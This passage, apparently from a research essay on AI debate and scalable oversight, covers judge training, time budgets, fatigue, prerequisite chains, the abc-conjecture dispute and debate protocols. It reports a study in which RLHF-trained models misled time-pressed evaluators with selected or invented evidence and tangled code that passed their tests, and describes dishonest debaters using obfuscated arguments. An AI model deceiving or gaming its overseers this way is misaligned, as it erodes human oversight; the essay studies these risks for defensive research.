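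American courts face a related problem in death-penalty trials. They exclude potential jurors whose opposition to the death penalty would prevent them from following the law. The rule concerns sentencing, but the same jurors also decide guilt, and studies have generally found that those who remain are more willing to convict.

Paired questions remove the crudest form of this bias, because a judge who follows either rule earns no points. A subtler form affects judges who disagree with the lesson for good reasons. Someone might refuse to choose between the job-training courses because the job centre could also have sent the most motivated people to one of them. A two-choice test would mark this judge wrong for being careful. The designers can add "there isn't enough information" as an answer and include some questions for which it is correct.

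Judges should also be able to pass the check without accepting everything the teacher believes. A judge can correctly answer a question about what follows from the glossary's definition while thinking the definition is bad. The judge can then send an objection to the referee, who may discover a problem that both debaters missed.

Designers can test whether a check selects for agreement by also collecting verdicts from the judges who failed it, without counting those verdicts in the result. The questions should have known answers, with splitting the table correct for some and using the totals correct for others. If the check measures understanding, the judges who passed should do better than those who failed on both kinds. If they do better when splitting is right but worse when the totals are right, the check is selecting judges who prefer to split tables.

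## Setting the time and attention budget

If a judge spends 90 minutes on a lesson and a comprehension check, then 10 minutes on a debate, preparation takes 90% of the time. That is too much for a single verdict, but reasonable if the judge will use the lesson for a hundred. The table shows one way to divide the time.

| Stage | Minutes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson and practice problems | 50 | Once per concept |
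| Comprehension check | 20 | Once per concept |
| Reserve for a second lesson and a retake | 20 | Once per concept |
| Reading the argument | 6 | Every verdict |
| Checking the disputed step | 3 | Every verdict |
| Giving the verdict and a reason | 1 | Every verdict |

The 50 minutes are close to what Harvard students typically spent with their physics tutor, and the 10 minutes per verdict match the target in OpenAI's physics debates. The short lesson on confounders might need only half as long. Skipping a lesson doesn't always save time, since the non-experts who attempted GPQA spent over half an hour on each question and still did badly.

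### The cost of one verdict

If the lesson and check take L minutes, each verdict takes t minutes, and the judge uses the lesson for n verdicts, then each verdict costs

t + L/n minutes.

With L = 90 and t = 10, the cost falls quickly at first and then levels off.

| Verdicts per lesson | Minutes per verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 30 | 13 |
| 100 | 10.9 |

Judges who fail the check increase the time needed per verdict. If only two-thirds pass, each usable judge requires 135 minutes of preparation, and thirty verdicts take an average of 14.5 minutes each, including that preparation.

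Training an AI system can require thousands of verdicts, so lessons suit it well if the same concepts keep coming up. Suppose the designers need 3,000 verdicts on questions about confounding, and each judge takes a 90-minute lesson and then spends ten minutes on each verdict. The work takes 5,000 hours if 3,000 judges give one verdict each, but only 650 if 100 judges give thirty each. Ten judges giving 300 each would need 515 hours, but one judge's misunderstanding would then affect a tenth of the training data, a risk not worth the 135 hours saved.

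Only verdicts that use the same concept count towards n. A judge who gives thirty verdicts on thirty different concepts spends 100 minutes on each, and a question that needs many linked concepts takes even longer. Designers should therefore sort questions by concept before assigning them. Each batch should include both kinds of table, as the comprehension check does.

### A single high-stakes decision

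When a judge has to make one important decision, such as whether to release an AI system, the concept may never come up again, in which case n is 1. The lesson can still be worthwhile. Suppose a judge's time costs $100 an hour and a 90-minute lesson raises the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 80%. The lesson costs $150, so it pays for itself if a wrong verdict would do more than $750 of damage. If the judge instead uses the concept in thirty training verdicts, the lesson costs $5 per verdict and pays for itself if each wrong verdict would do more than $25 of damage.

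An expert who already has the concept may be cheaper. If the expert charges k times as much per minute and takes just as long over the debate, teaching a non-expert is cheaper only when

n > L / ((k − 1)t).

If the expert charges five times as much as the non-expert, the right-hand side is 2.25, so teaching becomes cheaper at the third verdict. For a single decision, the expert costs as much as 50 minutes of the non-expert's time, while the lesson and verdict take the non-expert 100 minutes. The case for teaching before a one-off decision is therefore strongest when no independent expert exists or when the person who must decide can't delegate the decision.

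### Forgetting and review

The formula assumes that the judge remembers the lesson for all n verdicts. The classic measurements of forgetting come from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised nonsense syllables around 1880 and recorded how much effort he saved when relearning them. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning rows of 13 syllables.

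| Delay | Effort saved, Ebbinghaus | Effort saved, Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

People remember meaningful ideas much better than nonsense syllables, so these figures are a pessimistic estimate of how much of a lesson a judge would forget. If a judge forgot confounding as fast as Dros forgot syllables, relearning a 90-minute lesson the next day would take about 61 minutes. Spread over thirty verdicts, that is only two minutes each, so forgetting is mainly a problem for judges who give a verdict only occasionally and might spend the full hour relearning for a single one.

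Spreading study over several days slows forgetting. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) combined 31 results from classroom research with more than 3,000 learners. Those who spread out their practice did better than those who did it all at once by 0.54 standard deviations (95% interval 0.31 to 0.77).

The advantage of spacing out study may not appear straight away. *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales* describes an experiment in which one group studied French words over three days and another studied them in a single day. The groups did equally well on an immediate test, but the three-day group did better four days later. So a judge can take the lesson in one sitting if every verdict is due that day, but should have review sessions if the work will last a month. According to *Parallels between spacing effects during behavioral and cellular learning*,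 the best gap between study sessions grows with the time until the learner needs the knowledge, and too long a gap makes memory worse.

Reviews add little time per verdict when judges give many verdicts. Four ten-minute reviews over a month, spread across 120 verdicts, add an average of 20 seconds per verdict. A review can consist of a new pair of transfer items, which also lets the designers check whether the judge can still apply the concept.

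### Attention over a long session

Thirty verdicts and a 90-minute lesson take six and a half hours, and a tired judge may make more mistakes. Radar operators in the Second World War began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes, and many laboratory experiments have since found similar declines. As a result, some workplaces have strict rules requiring breaks every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners and every 10 to 15 minutes for people who examine cervical screening samples.

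Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found no such decline in real work. They analysed how 360 experts examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. Over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, they continued to find the same share of cancers. They also raised fewer false alarms, as the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

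Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became less willing to call a case suspicious as the session went on. This did no measurable harm in England, but an earlier Norwegian study found a small drop in detected cancers and a larger drop in false alarms. A judge who decides whether to accept an AI's answer could similarly start approving more answers, both correct and incorrect.

The evidence is less clear for debates, which take minutes of careful reading and involve ideas the judge has just learned. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people picked which of two texts seemed human, and their choices barely changed across the early, middle and late parts of a session. But those judgments were also quick, and a quarter took less than 10.6 seconds.

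It seems reasonable to let judges choose their own breaks and to measure drift directly by hiding questions with known answers throughout the session, including some where the AI is wrong. If three of thirty verdicts are tests, the session uses 14.4 minutes of judge time per non-test verdict instead of 13.

### When evaluators run short of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied how people with little time evaluate a model trained to win approval. The study used 250 questions about long stories and 250 programming problems. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers after seeing the model's argument for one of them. They could consult the story, but reading all of its roughly 5,000 tokens would have taken about 15 minutes. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the code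 was correct and could run their own tests.

The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. On the stories, they trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers. On the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

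| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They were trying as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. The trained models got better at defending wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

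Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When they repeated the training with general preferences, the full stories, a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

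They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. The original researchers reply that a reward model without the story imitates a person who has no time to read it. That fairly describes some human evaluation, but not training in general.

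The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The human error rates are still informative, because people approved most of the wrong story answers from the trained models. However, nobody had more time, so the experiment can't show how many errors a longer limit would have prevented.

Time pressure can also lead people to skip the checking. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three small teams used AI tools to do research against a deadline, and reading the results was the first thing they put off. One team dropped a procedure for challenging the AI's answers because it didn't work well in the time available. A judge with a single time limit might rush the lesson to get to the debate. Separate limits for the lesson, the check and each verdict would prevent this.

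### Arguments that are quicker to check

A word limit is a crude way to save a judge's time. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer one on familiar material may be easy to assess. For example, a judge needs the whole lesson to check the sentence "The totals are confounded."

It may be better to train the AI to write arguments that people can check quickly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was valid. When the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers, people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. The researchers then trained the model to convince a smaller model, sometimes with a correct solution and sometimes with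 an incorrect one, while the smaller model learned to tell them apart. After several rounds, people could check the solutions meant to be correct about as well as they could before any training, and the model solved more problems than at the start.

The model trained to write easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the original model unchanged and training a second one to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The translations seemed clearer and accuracy did not fall, but the researchers have not yet measured the benefit with people.

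Tools that help people find evidence may save time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers with either a full document or one of two automated aids. The groups took different amounts of time, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

### Theories that count the judge's effort

Theorists have begun to calculate how little a judge needs to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the question and the debate, to be sure of the right answer. The definition assumes that one debater is honest and plays perfectly.

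As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out a whole calculation, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has s simple logical steps, naming one takes log₂ s bits. The judge also reads Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, so the total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. They also prove that no method can do substantially better when the answer depends on every bit of the question.

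This measure leaves out the time spent teaching the judge. The judge is assumed to know already how each step works, and the debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power. If reading and checking took 20 seconds per bit, the judge would need less than eight minutes for a million-step calculation and about 14 for a trillion-step one. A 90-minute lesson would take far longer than either. In the kidney-stone debate, the judge might have to check only the step from "doctors saw the stone size first and it affected both their choice and the outcome" to "split the table", but would need a whole lesson to understand it, even though reading it takes seconds.

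Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count the human judgments a debate needs instead of bits. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her by picking one of them at random. If the debate continues through d levels, the chance is at least 1 in 4ᵈ, and the judge needs on the order of 4ᵈ verdicts to catch a lie. (If a single error would overturn Alice's case, Bob can point that out and win.) Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers.

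They also leave out teaching, but their result suggests how a lesson could save time even on one question. With three levels, the judge needs roughly 64 verdicts, or 640 minutes at ten minutes each. If a 90-minute lesson let the judge decide claims one level higher, about 16 verdicts would be enough, and the total, including the lesson, would fall to 250 minutes.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, counts how many wrong answers the AI proposes while it learns what the judge will accept. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be using, but not which one. For each set, the paper defines a "debate learning dimension" and proves that it equals the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters with a fixed strategy can guarantee. Debaters who oppose each other can do much worse. In one example, they may be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating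 debaters make at most one mistake.

In this model, if the judge misjudges k rounds, the debaters may make on the order of k × d mistakes. A matching upper bound shows that a suitable random strategy keeps the expected number to at most 16kd. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, the number of mistakes eventually grows only about as fast as the number of false labels.

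Again, nobody teaches the judge, and the result doesn't account for the time a verdict takes. But it strengthens the case for a lesson in training. A judge with the loose definition of confounding could misjudge every case that involves an effect of the treatment. If 50 of 1,000 questions are such cases, k could reach 50, and each error could cause several more in what the AI learns.

### When to lengthen, shorten or stop

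These rules follow from the formula and the evidence above, but nobody has tested them together.

1. Lengthen the lesson when judges with plenty of time still get paired cases wrong in the same direction. Thirty more minutes of teaching add one minute to each of thirty verdicts.
2. Allow more time per verdict when judges pass the check but get debates with known answers wrong. Give a random half of them twice as long, and keep the longer limit only if they do better.
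3. Shorten the argument when judges give many verdicts per lesson. At thirty verdicts, halving the argument and verdict time saves five minutes each, while halving the lesson saves only 1.5. Remove late rounds first, since they rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, and keep the worked examples.
4. Before a judge returns to a concept after a day or more, give them a new pair of transfer items. Reteach only if they get one wrong.
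5. End the session when a judge's accuracy on the hidden test questions drops, or when they start approving more wrong answers.
6. Count the verdict as an abstention if time runs out before the judge has checked the disputed step.
7. Stop teaching when a second lesson brings no improvement, or when an expert would cost less.

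## Concepts that depend on long chains of other concepts

A short lesson can teach confounding because most adults already know what a percentage is and what it means for one thing to influence another. A judge who had to learn those ideas first would need more time and would have more chances to make mistakes. Some concepts in mathematics and science depend on dozens of others that few people ever learn.

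### Prerequisite graphs

A prerequisite graph is a diagram with a dot for each concept and an arrow from one concept to another if a learner needs the first to understand the second. The table lists the arrows for the adjusted success rate, which compares the two kidney-stone treatments on the same mix of patients.

| Concept | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Percentage | – |
| Influence | – |
| Weighted average | Percentage |
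| Confounder | Influence |
| Adjusted success rate | Weighted average and confounder |

The longest chain here has three concepts, but a judge who knows nothing on the list has five to learn. Teaching time is the total number of minutes needed to teach the target concept and all the concepts it depends on, leaving out any the judge already knows and counting each one only once. A judge who already understands percentages and influence has three left. The chains matter because misunderstanding one concept leads to misunderstanding the concepts that depend on it. For example, a judge who confuses influence with association will misunderstand confounders and then adjusted rates, but can still learn weighted averages.

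Joshi (2025), in *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture*, describes part of a much larger graph of concepts. Readers who want to follow even the outline of that claimed proof should start with the classical theory of certain doughnut-shaped surfaces, then read a 2001 proof of a related conjecture in geometry, which is simpler than the original proof. Each of these depends on its own graph of concepts, which would take most people years to learn.

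### How the risk compounds

If a judge learns each of n concepts with probability p, the chance of learning them all is pⁿ. With twelve concepts and p = 0.9, that is 28%. Raising p to 0.98 brings it to 78%, and a 90% chance of learning all twelve requires p to be about 0.991.

The formula assumes that learning one concept is independent of learning another. That isn't true of a real chain, because a judge who misses an early concept will probably miss the later ones too. The formula still works if p is the chance that a judge learns a concept after learning all the concepts it depends on.

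It also treats all judges alike. Suppose half of them learn each concept with probability 0.98 and the other half with probability 0.82. The average is still 0.9, but 44% of judges now learn all twelve, and about nine in ten of those come from the stronger half. Average results on single concepts therefore don't show how many judges will learn a whole chain.

Checking that the judge has learned each concept before starting the next makes a large difference, provided that reteaching works. In the last two rows of the table, 5.5% of judges who haven't learned a concept still pass the check, which is the chance of guessing at least eight of ten two-choice questions correctly.

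| Teaching twelve concepts | Chance of learning all |
|---|---|
| One lesson each, p = 0.9 | 28% |
| One lesson each, p = 0.98 | 78% |
| p = 0.9, perfect checks, second lesson equally good | 89% |
| p = 0.9, imperfect checks, second lesson equally good | 83% |
| p = 0.9, imperfect checks, second lesson works half the time | 52% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for judges with a stubborn misconception. A single test at the end would take less time, but the designers would learn from it only that something had gone wrong, not where. Twelve 90-minute lessons take 18 hours, which adds 36 minutes to each verdict even if the judge gives thirty of them.

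### How far practice shortens the chain

Experts cope with long chains partly by chunking, or treating a familiar group of items as one. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four, but the master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged randomly. An experienced judge can likewise hold "confounder" in mind as one idea instead of two conditions and a causal order.

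Chunks take a long time to build and are of little use for other kinds of material. In another experiment, a student practised memorising digits for more than 230 hours and went from recalling about seven digits to about 80. He did this mostly by treating groups of digits as running times, and his memory for letters stayed at about six.

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) measured ordinary learning in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, using 1.3 million observations from online practice in mathematics, science and languages. Even after lectures or reading, students answered only about 65% of questions correctly when they began to practise a skill. Each practice opportunity then raised the odds of a correct answer by about 10%. Students' starting accuracy differed greatly, from about 55% in the lower half to 75% in the upper half, but they improved at surprisingly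 similar rates.

At that rate, a student who starts at 65% needs about 16 practice questions to reach 90% and 33 to reach 98%. Twelve concepts would take 192 questions at the 90% level and 396 at the 98% level. The higher total extrapolates the pattern too far to be reliable, and answering a question correctly isn't the same as having the concept. Still, these figures suggest that raising the chance of having all twelve concepts from 28% to 78% takes roughly twice as much practice.

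Someone who starts at 75% reaches 90% after about 11 questions, compared with 20 for someone who starts at 55%. So designers will probably save more time by recruiting judges who already know some of the prerequisite concepts than by looking for fast learners. Practice makes the concepts a judge has learned easier to use and shortens the chain for the next topic that shares them, but a newcomer still has to learn every concept in the chain.

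### The claimed proof of the abc conjecture

Mathematicians have spent 14 years disputing a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, and the person who claimed it was also the main teacher of its new concepts. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c and no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6. Here c is larger than d, which is unusual. The conjecture is that for every ε above zero, only finitely many such triples have c greater than d to the power 1 + ε.

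In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, announced a proof based on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed alone over some 20 years. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, the work is 1,000 pages long, with pages of cryptic definitions leading to very brief proofs, and Mochizuki refused to travel abroad to explain it. In 2015 Davide Castelvecchi reported in *Nature* that Mochizuki thought a graduate student would need about ten years to understand the work. Ivan Fesenko, a supporter, estimated that an expert in the field would need 500 hours.

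In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) gives a simplified picture of the idea behind IUT. There are two copies of the whole numbers, and each number in one copy is matched with its Nth power in the other. If N is 2, then 2 matches 4 and 3 matches 9. This matching preserves multiplication but not addition. The product 2 × 3 = 6 matches 36, which is 4 × 9, but the sum 2 + 3 = 5 matches 25, while 4 + 9 is 13. IUT is supposed to describe both copies within one framework, using only what they share, with a small error.

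The framework is meant to limit a quantity called height, which for a whole number is its logarithm. Taking the Nth power of a number multiplies its height h by N. If Nh and h can be proved equal within the framework, up to an error e, then Nh ≤ h + e, so h is at most e/(N − 1). With N = 10 and e = 18, for example, h is at most 2. Mochizuki argues for a limit of this kind on the heights of certain curves, which would imply the abc conjecture.

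Peter Scholze, who holds a Fields Medal, and Jakob Stix travelled to Japan in 2018 to discuss the proof with him. They came away convinced that it had a serious gap that nobody could repair, at the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in the third of his papers. In their view, mathematicians can treat the copies as the same without losing anything relevant, and consistent bookkeeping then makes the error as large as the effect. In the simplified example, e becomes 9h, so the inequality becomes 10h ≤ h + 9h, which is true for every h and therefore puts no limit on h.

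Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix were treating different objects as the same, and that they did not understand his work. He has maintained this position. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) has a long section on "mathematical misunderstandings", part of which covers when copies count as the same.

An outsider can't tell much from this reply. Mochizuki would give it if the critics had misunderstood, but he might also give it sincerely if the proof had a gap he couldn't see. Anyone who wanted to settle the matter had to learn the theory from him or from the few people who had already accepted it.

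Mochizuki describes the dispute as a set of vicious cycles. When supporters tell other mathematicians that the disputed logic is simple, the mathematicians feel insulted or find it inconceivable that such simple logic could prove so much. The mathematicians want a clear summary before they spend months on the papers, but the supporters answer that only detailed study brings understanding. O'Neil (2012) had already argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that the burden lies with the claimant and that other mathematicians have no duty to try to understand.

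#### The position in 2026

A journal published the proof in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, although other editors handled the paper. Publication changed few minds. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most specialists still regard the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, and hardly any will discuss it publicly. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes the remaining believers as a small circle based in Kyoto and Nottingham.

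Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. Joshi defends the theory but finds the original account incomplete, because a theorem Mochizuki relies on can't supply the many distinct structures his argument needs. Joshi argues that these structures do exist, but for a deeper reason.

Mochizuki is now translating the proof into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He has planned five stages, beginning with the disputed step, and in April 2026 the work was still early in the first. He reports that unreleased code for part of that step ended the same vicious cycles among Lean experts who knew little of his theory. If the finished code compiles, it will show that the corollary follows from the theorem as he has formalised it. People outside his group would then have to confirm that the formal version matches the original,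 and the theorem itself would still need a proof.

A protocol can avoid some of this trouble by not allowing "you have not understood" as a complete answer. The claimant would have to produce a small case in which treating the copies as the same gives a wrong result that both sides can calculate. Someone other than the claimant should also write the comprehension check, because Scholze would presumably fail one written by Mochizuki.

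### Whether debate needs only one branch

Supporters of debate argue that a judge can handle long chains of concepts because the debaters follow only the branch they disagree about. For example, an argument that splits into three sub-claims at each of four levels ends in 81 basic claims, but the judge rules on only one of them and needs only the concepts for that branch.

The saving is smaller than it looks because the judge also has to see, at each level, why the sub-claims would establish the claim above them. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees before the debate on a simple rule for combining answers, and that people can easily verify that each breakdown fits it. A judge with a concept gap may be unable to verify this, as with the kidney-stone sub-questions.

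Debate also narrows the argument a judge has to assess without reducing the number of concepts needed to understand the disputed claim. If that claim rests on twelve unfamiliar concepts, the judge still needs all twelve. In the dispute over the claimed proof of the abc conjecture, the two sides did what debaters are supposed to do and narrowed 1,000 pages to one step. They still couldn't agree, because whether certain copies of a mathematical object may be treated as the same depends on what the rest of the theory does with them.

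Nobody knows in advance which branch the debaters will reach, so the teacher must either teach every branch before the debate or interrupt it to teach. A dishonest debater can choose the branch that is hardest to teach. When designers use thousands of debates to train an AI system, different debates end on different branches, so the judges as a group may still need to learn most of the graph.

### Obfuscated arguments

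Scholze and Stix could point to the step they rejected in Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, but in an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible parts that neither debater can find the error. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in their 2020 follow-up to the OpenAI physics debates. Teaching the judge new concepts doesn't solve it, because neither debater knows where the error is.

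Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. Bob knows that her conclusion is false but can only guess which step is wrong, so he has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. If that step splits into another 100, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. The judge can't reject every long argument that Bob disputes, because a sound proof may look the same.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which spares Bob from having to find the error. In outline, it works like this.

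1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach something a person can judge.

If Alice doesn't know where the error is, she can't reliably pick out a wrong estimate. But the protocol fails for her 100-step argument, because the verdict depends on differences between estimates that are too small for anyone to judge. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%. At 99.9% each, the chance is 90%. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which slightly different estimates would not change the conclusion.

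Li and colleagues also note that the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it allows some wrong answers, and that Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what Alice does.

### The instance-optimal protocol

Their own protocol, from October 2026, covers the same class of arguments but makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob then either wins by showing that her case is too sensitive to small errors, or picks one sub-claim at random for the next level, using probabilities that come from a quantity called fractional block sensitivity.

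Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors big enough to reverse Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one.

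In the earlier example, a claim is true if most papers support it. If Alice counts 66 of 99 papers in favour, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn her majority. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9. If she counts only 50 in favour, a single error among them overturns the majority, so each has a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

| Alice's case | Errors that would overturn it | ρ | ρ³, for three levels |
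|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| Twelve steps, all necessary | 1 | 12 | 1,728 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |

The last column gives roughly how many times the debaters must run the protocol to have a good chance of exposing a lie. Checking everything in the first row would take 99³ verdicts, or nearly a million. The protocol is "instance-optimal" because no other protocol that relies only on people's answers can do substantially better on any particular argument.

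Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, only how the argument fits together. But an honest Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim she proposes and find a breakdown that isn't too sensitive. In online comments about prover-estimator debate, Irving adds that the two debaters need similar abilities and rules of thumb, as copies of one model might have. If Alice is much stronger, she may construct arguments that Bob can't defend against.

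Li and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for arguments that rest on human judgment, and they are right when errors are scattered. If judges are wrong about 5% of the time, an argument with twelve necessary steps has a 46% chance of containing at least one misjudged step, while a conclusion supported by 66 papers to 33 would almost certainly survive. Unfortunately, a mathematical proof is a list of necessary steps, so the protocol often excludes the arguments with the longest chains of concepts.

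Stability doesn't protect against a concept gap either, because a missing concept produces many errors at once. If 20 of Alice's 66 papers split their tables by an effect of the treatment, a judge with the loose definition of confounding will accept all 20. In Irving's account, debate is a quick way to reach the answer people would give if they examined every branch. If people are systematically biased, examining every branch would also give a wrong answer, and debate would reach the same one.

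### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist at the alignment research organisation Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for 90 minutes at a conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by looking for their disagreements, raising a hand higher the more strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected superalignment, the task of making AI systems safe when they are far more capable than people, to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

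This matters for long chains because most ways of dealing with them rely on institutions. Somebody has to train judges for months, keep rival schools of teachers honest, and decline to act when no judge is competent. The abc dispute supports some of Yudkowsky's pessimism, because able people had years to resolve a disagreement over one step of a proof and never did. But the failure was partly procedural, since there was no requirement that the claimant teach, no independent test and no appointed referee.

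Irving warns that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight to supervise AI systems that do safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A judge of such a scheme may have to learn a long chain of new concepts while strongly wanting a particular verdict. Irving also considers most experiments since 2020 too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so their failure to find any provides little reassurance.

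### Ways round a long chain

A judge can accept an intermediate result (a lemma) that other judges have already ruled on. The judge then has to understand what the lemma states but not why it is true, which can remove a whole section of the graph of concepts to be learned. For that section, the judge relies on the earlier verdicts being right instead of on lessons. If an argument needs four lemmas and each verdict is independently right 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time. Taking a majority of three independent verdicts on each lemma raises this to 89%, but not if the judges share a misconception. Everyone must also use the same glossary, or a term's meaning may change between verdicts.

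Lean can settle mathematical lemmas much more reliably, and people have formalised results as large as Fermat's Last Theorem, as Hales notes. Xena reports that three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have already been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Designers should still test AI-written code before relying on it.

Designers can also divide the branches among several judges. If four judges learn three concepts each, with a 0.9 chance per concept, each has a 73% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 28%, the same as for one judge who learns all twelve, but the designers only have to replace the judges who fail. If they test people after their last lesson, they need to teach three concepts each to about 5.5 people on average to fill the four places, or 16 lessons in all. Finding one person who has learned all twelve takes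 about 3.5 people and 42 lessons. However, whoever combines the four answers still needs to understand how the branches fit together.

Training specialists makes sense when a field will produce many questions. Even Fesenko's 500 hours of training would add only ten minutes to each verdict if the specialists averaged 3,000 verdicts each, although giving that many would take a person months. Training time may be less of a problem than the specialists' independence. People who find a theory implausible tend to give up studying it, so those who finish are likely to believe it. Designers should also pay critics to complete the training, and record who drops out and why.

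A long argument can sometimes be shortened. OpenAI's results included a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Shortening a proof requires understanding it, so an expert may have to learn the long version before anyone else can read the short one. The shorter proof can also depend on just as many concepts. It would therefore be better to reward an AI for using fewer concepts that the judge doesn't know than for writing less.

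If none of this works, the judge should abstain. A judge who learns all twelve concepts 28% of the time, and otherwise guesses between two answers, will answer correctly about 64% of the time. A judge who misunderstands a concept in a way that produces a consistent error may do worse. Most mathematicians have in effect abstained on Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture. They treat the conjecture as open, without accepting the proof or concluding that the conjecture is false. A debate that forces the judge to choose between "proved" and "false" would remove that option, so the protocol should offer "not established" as a verdict.

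## How a truthful lesson can steer the verdict, and what limits it

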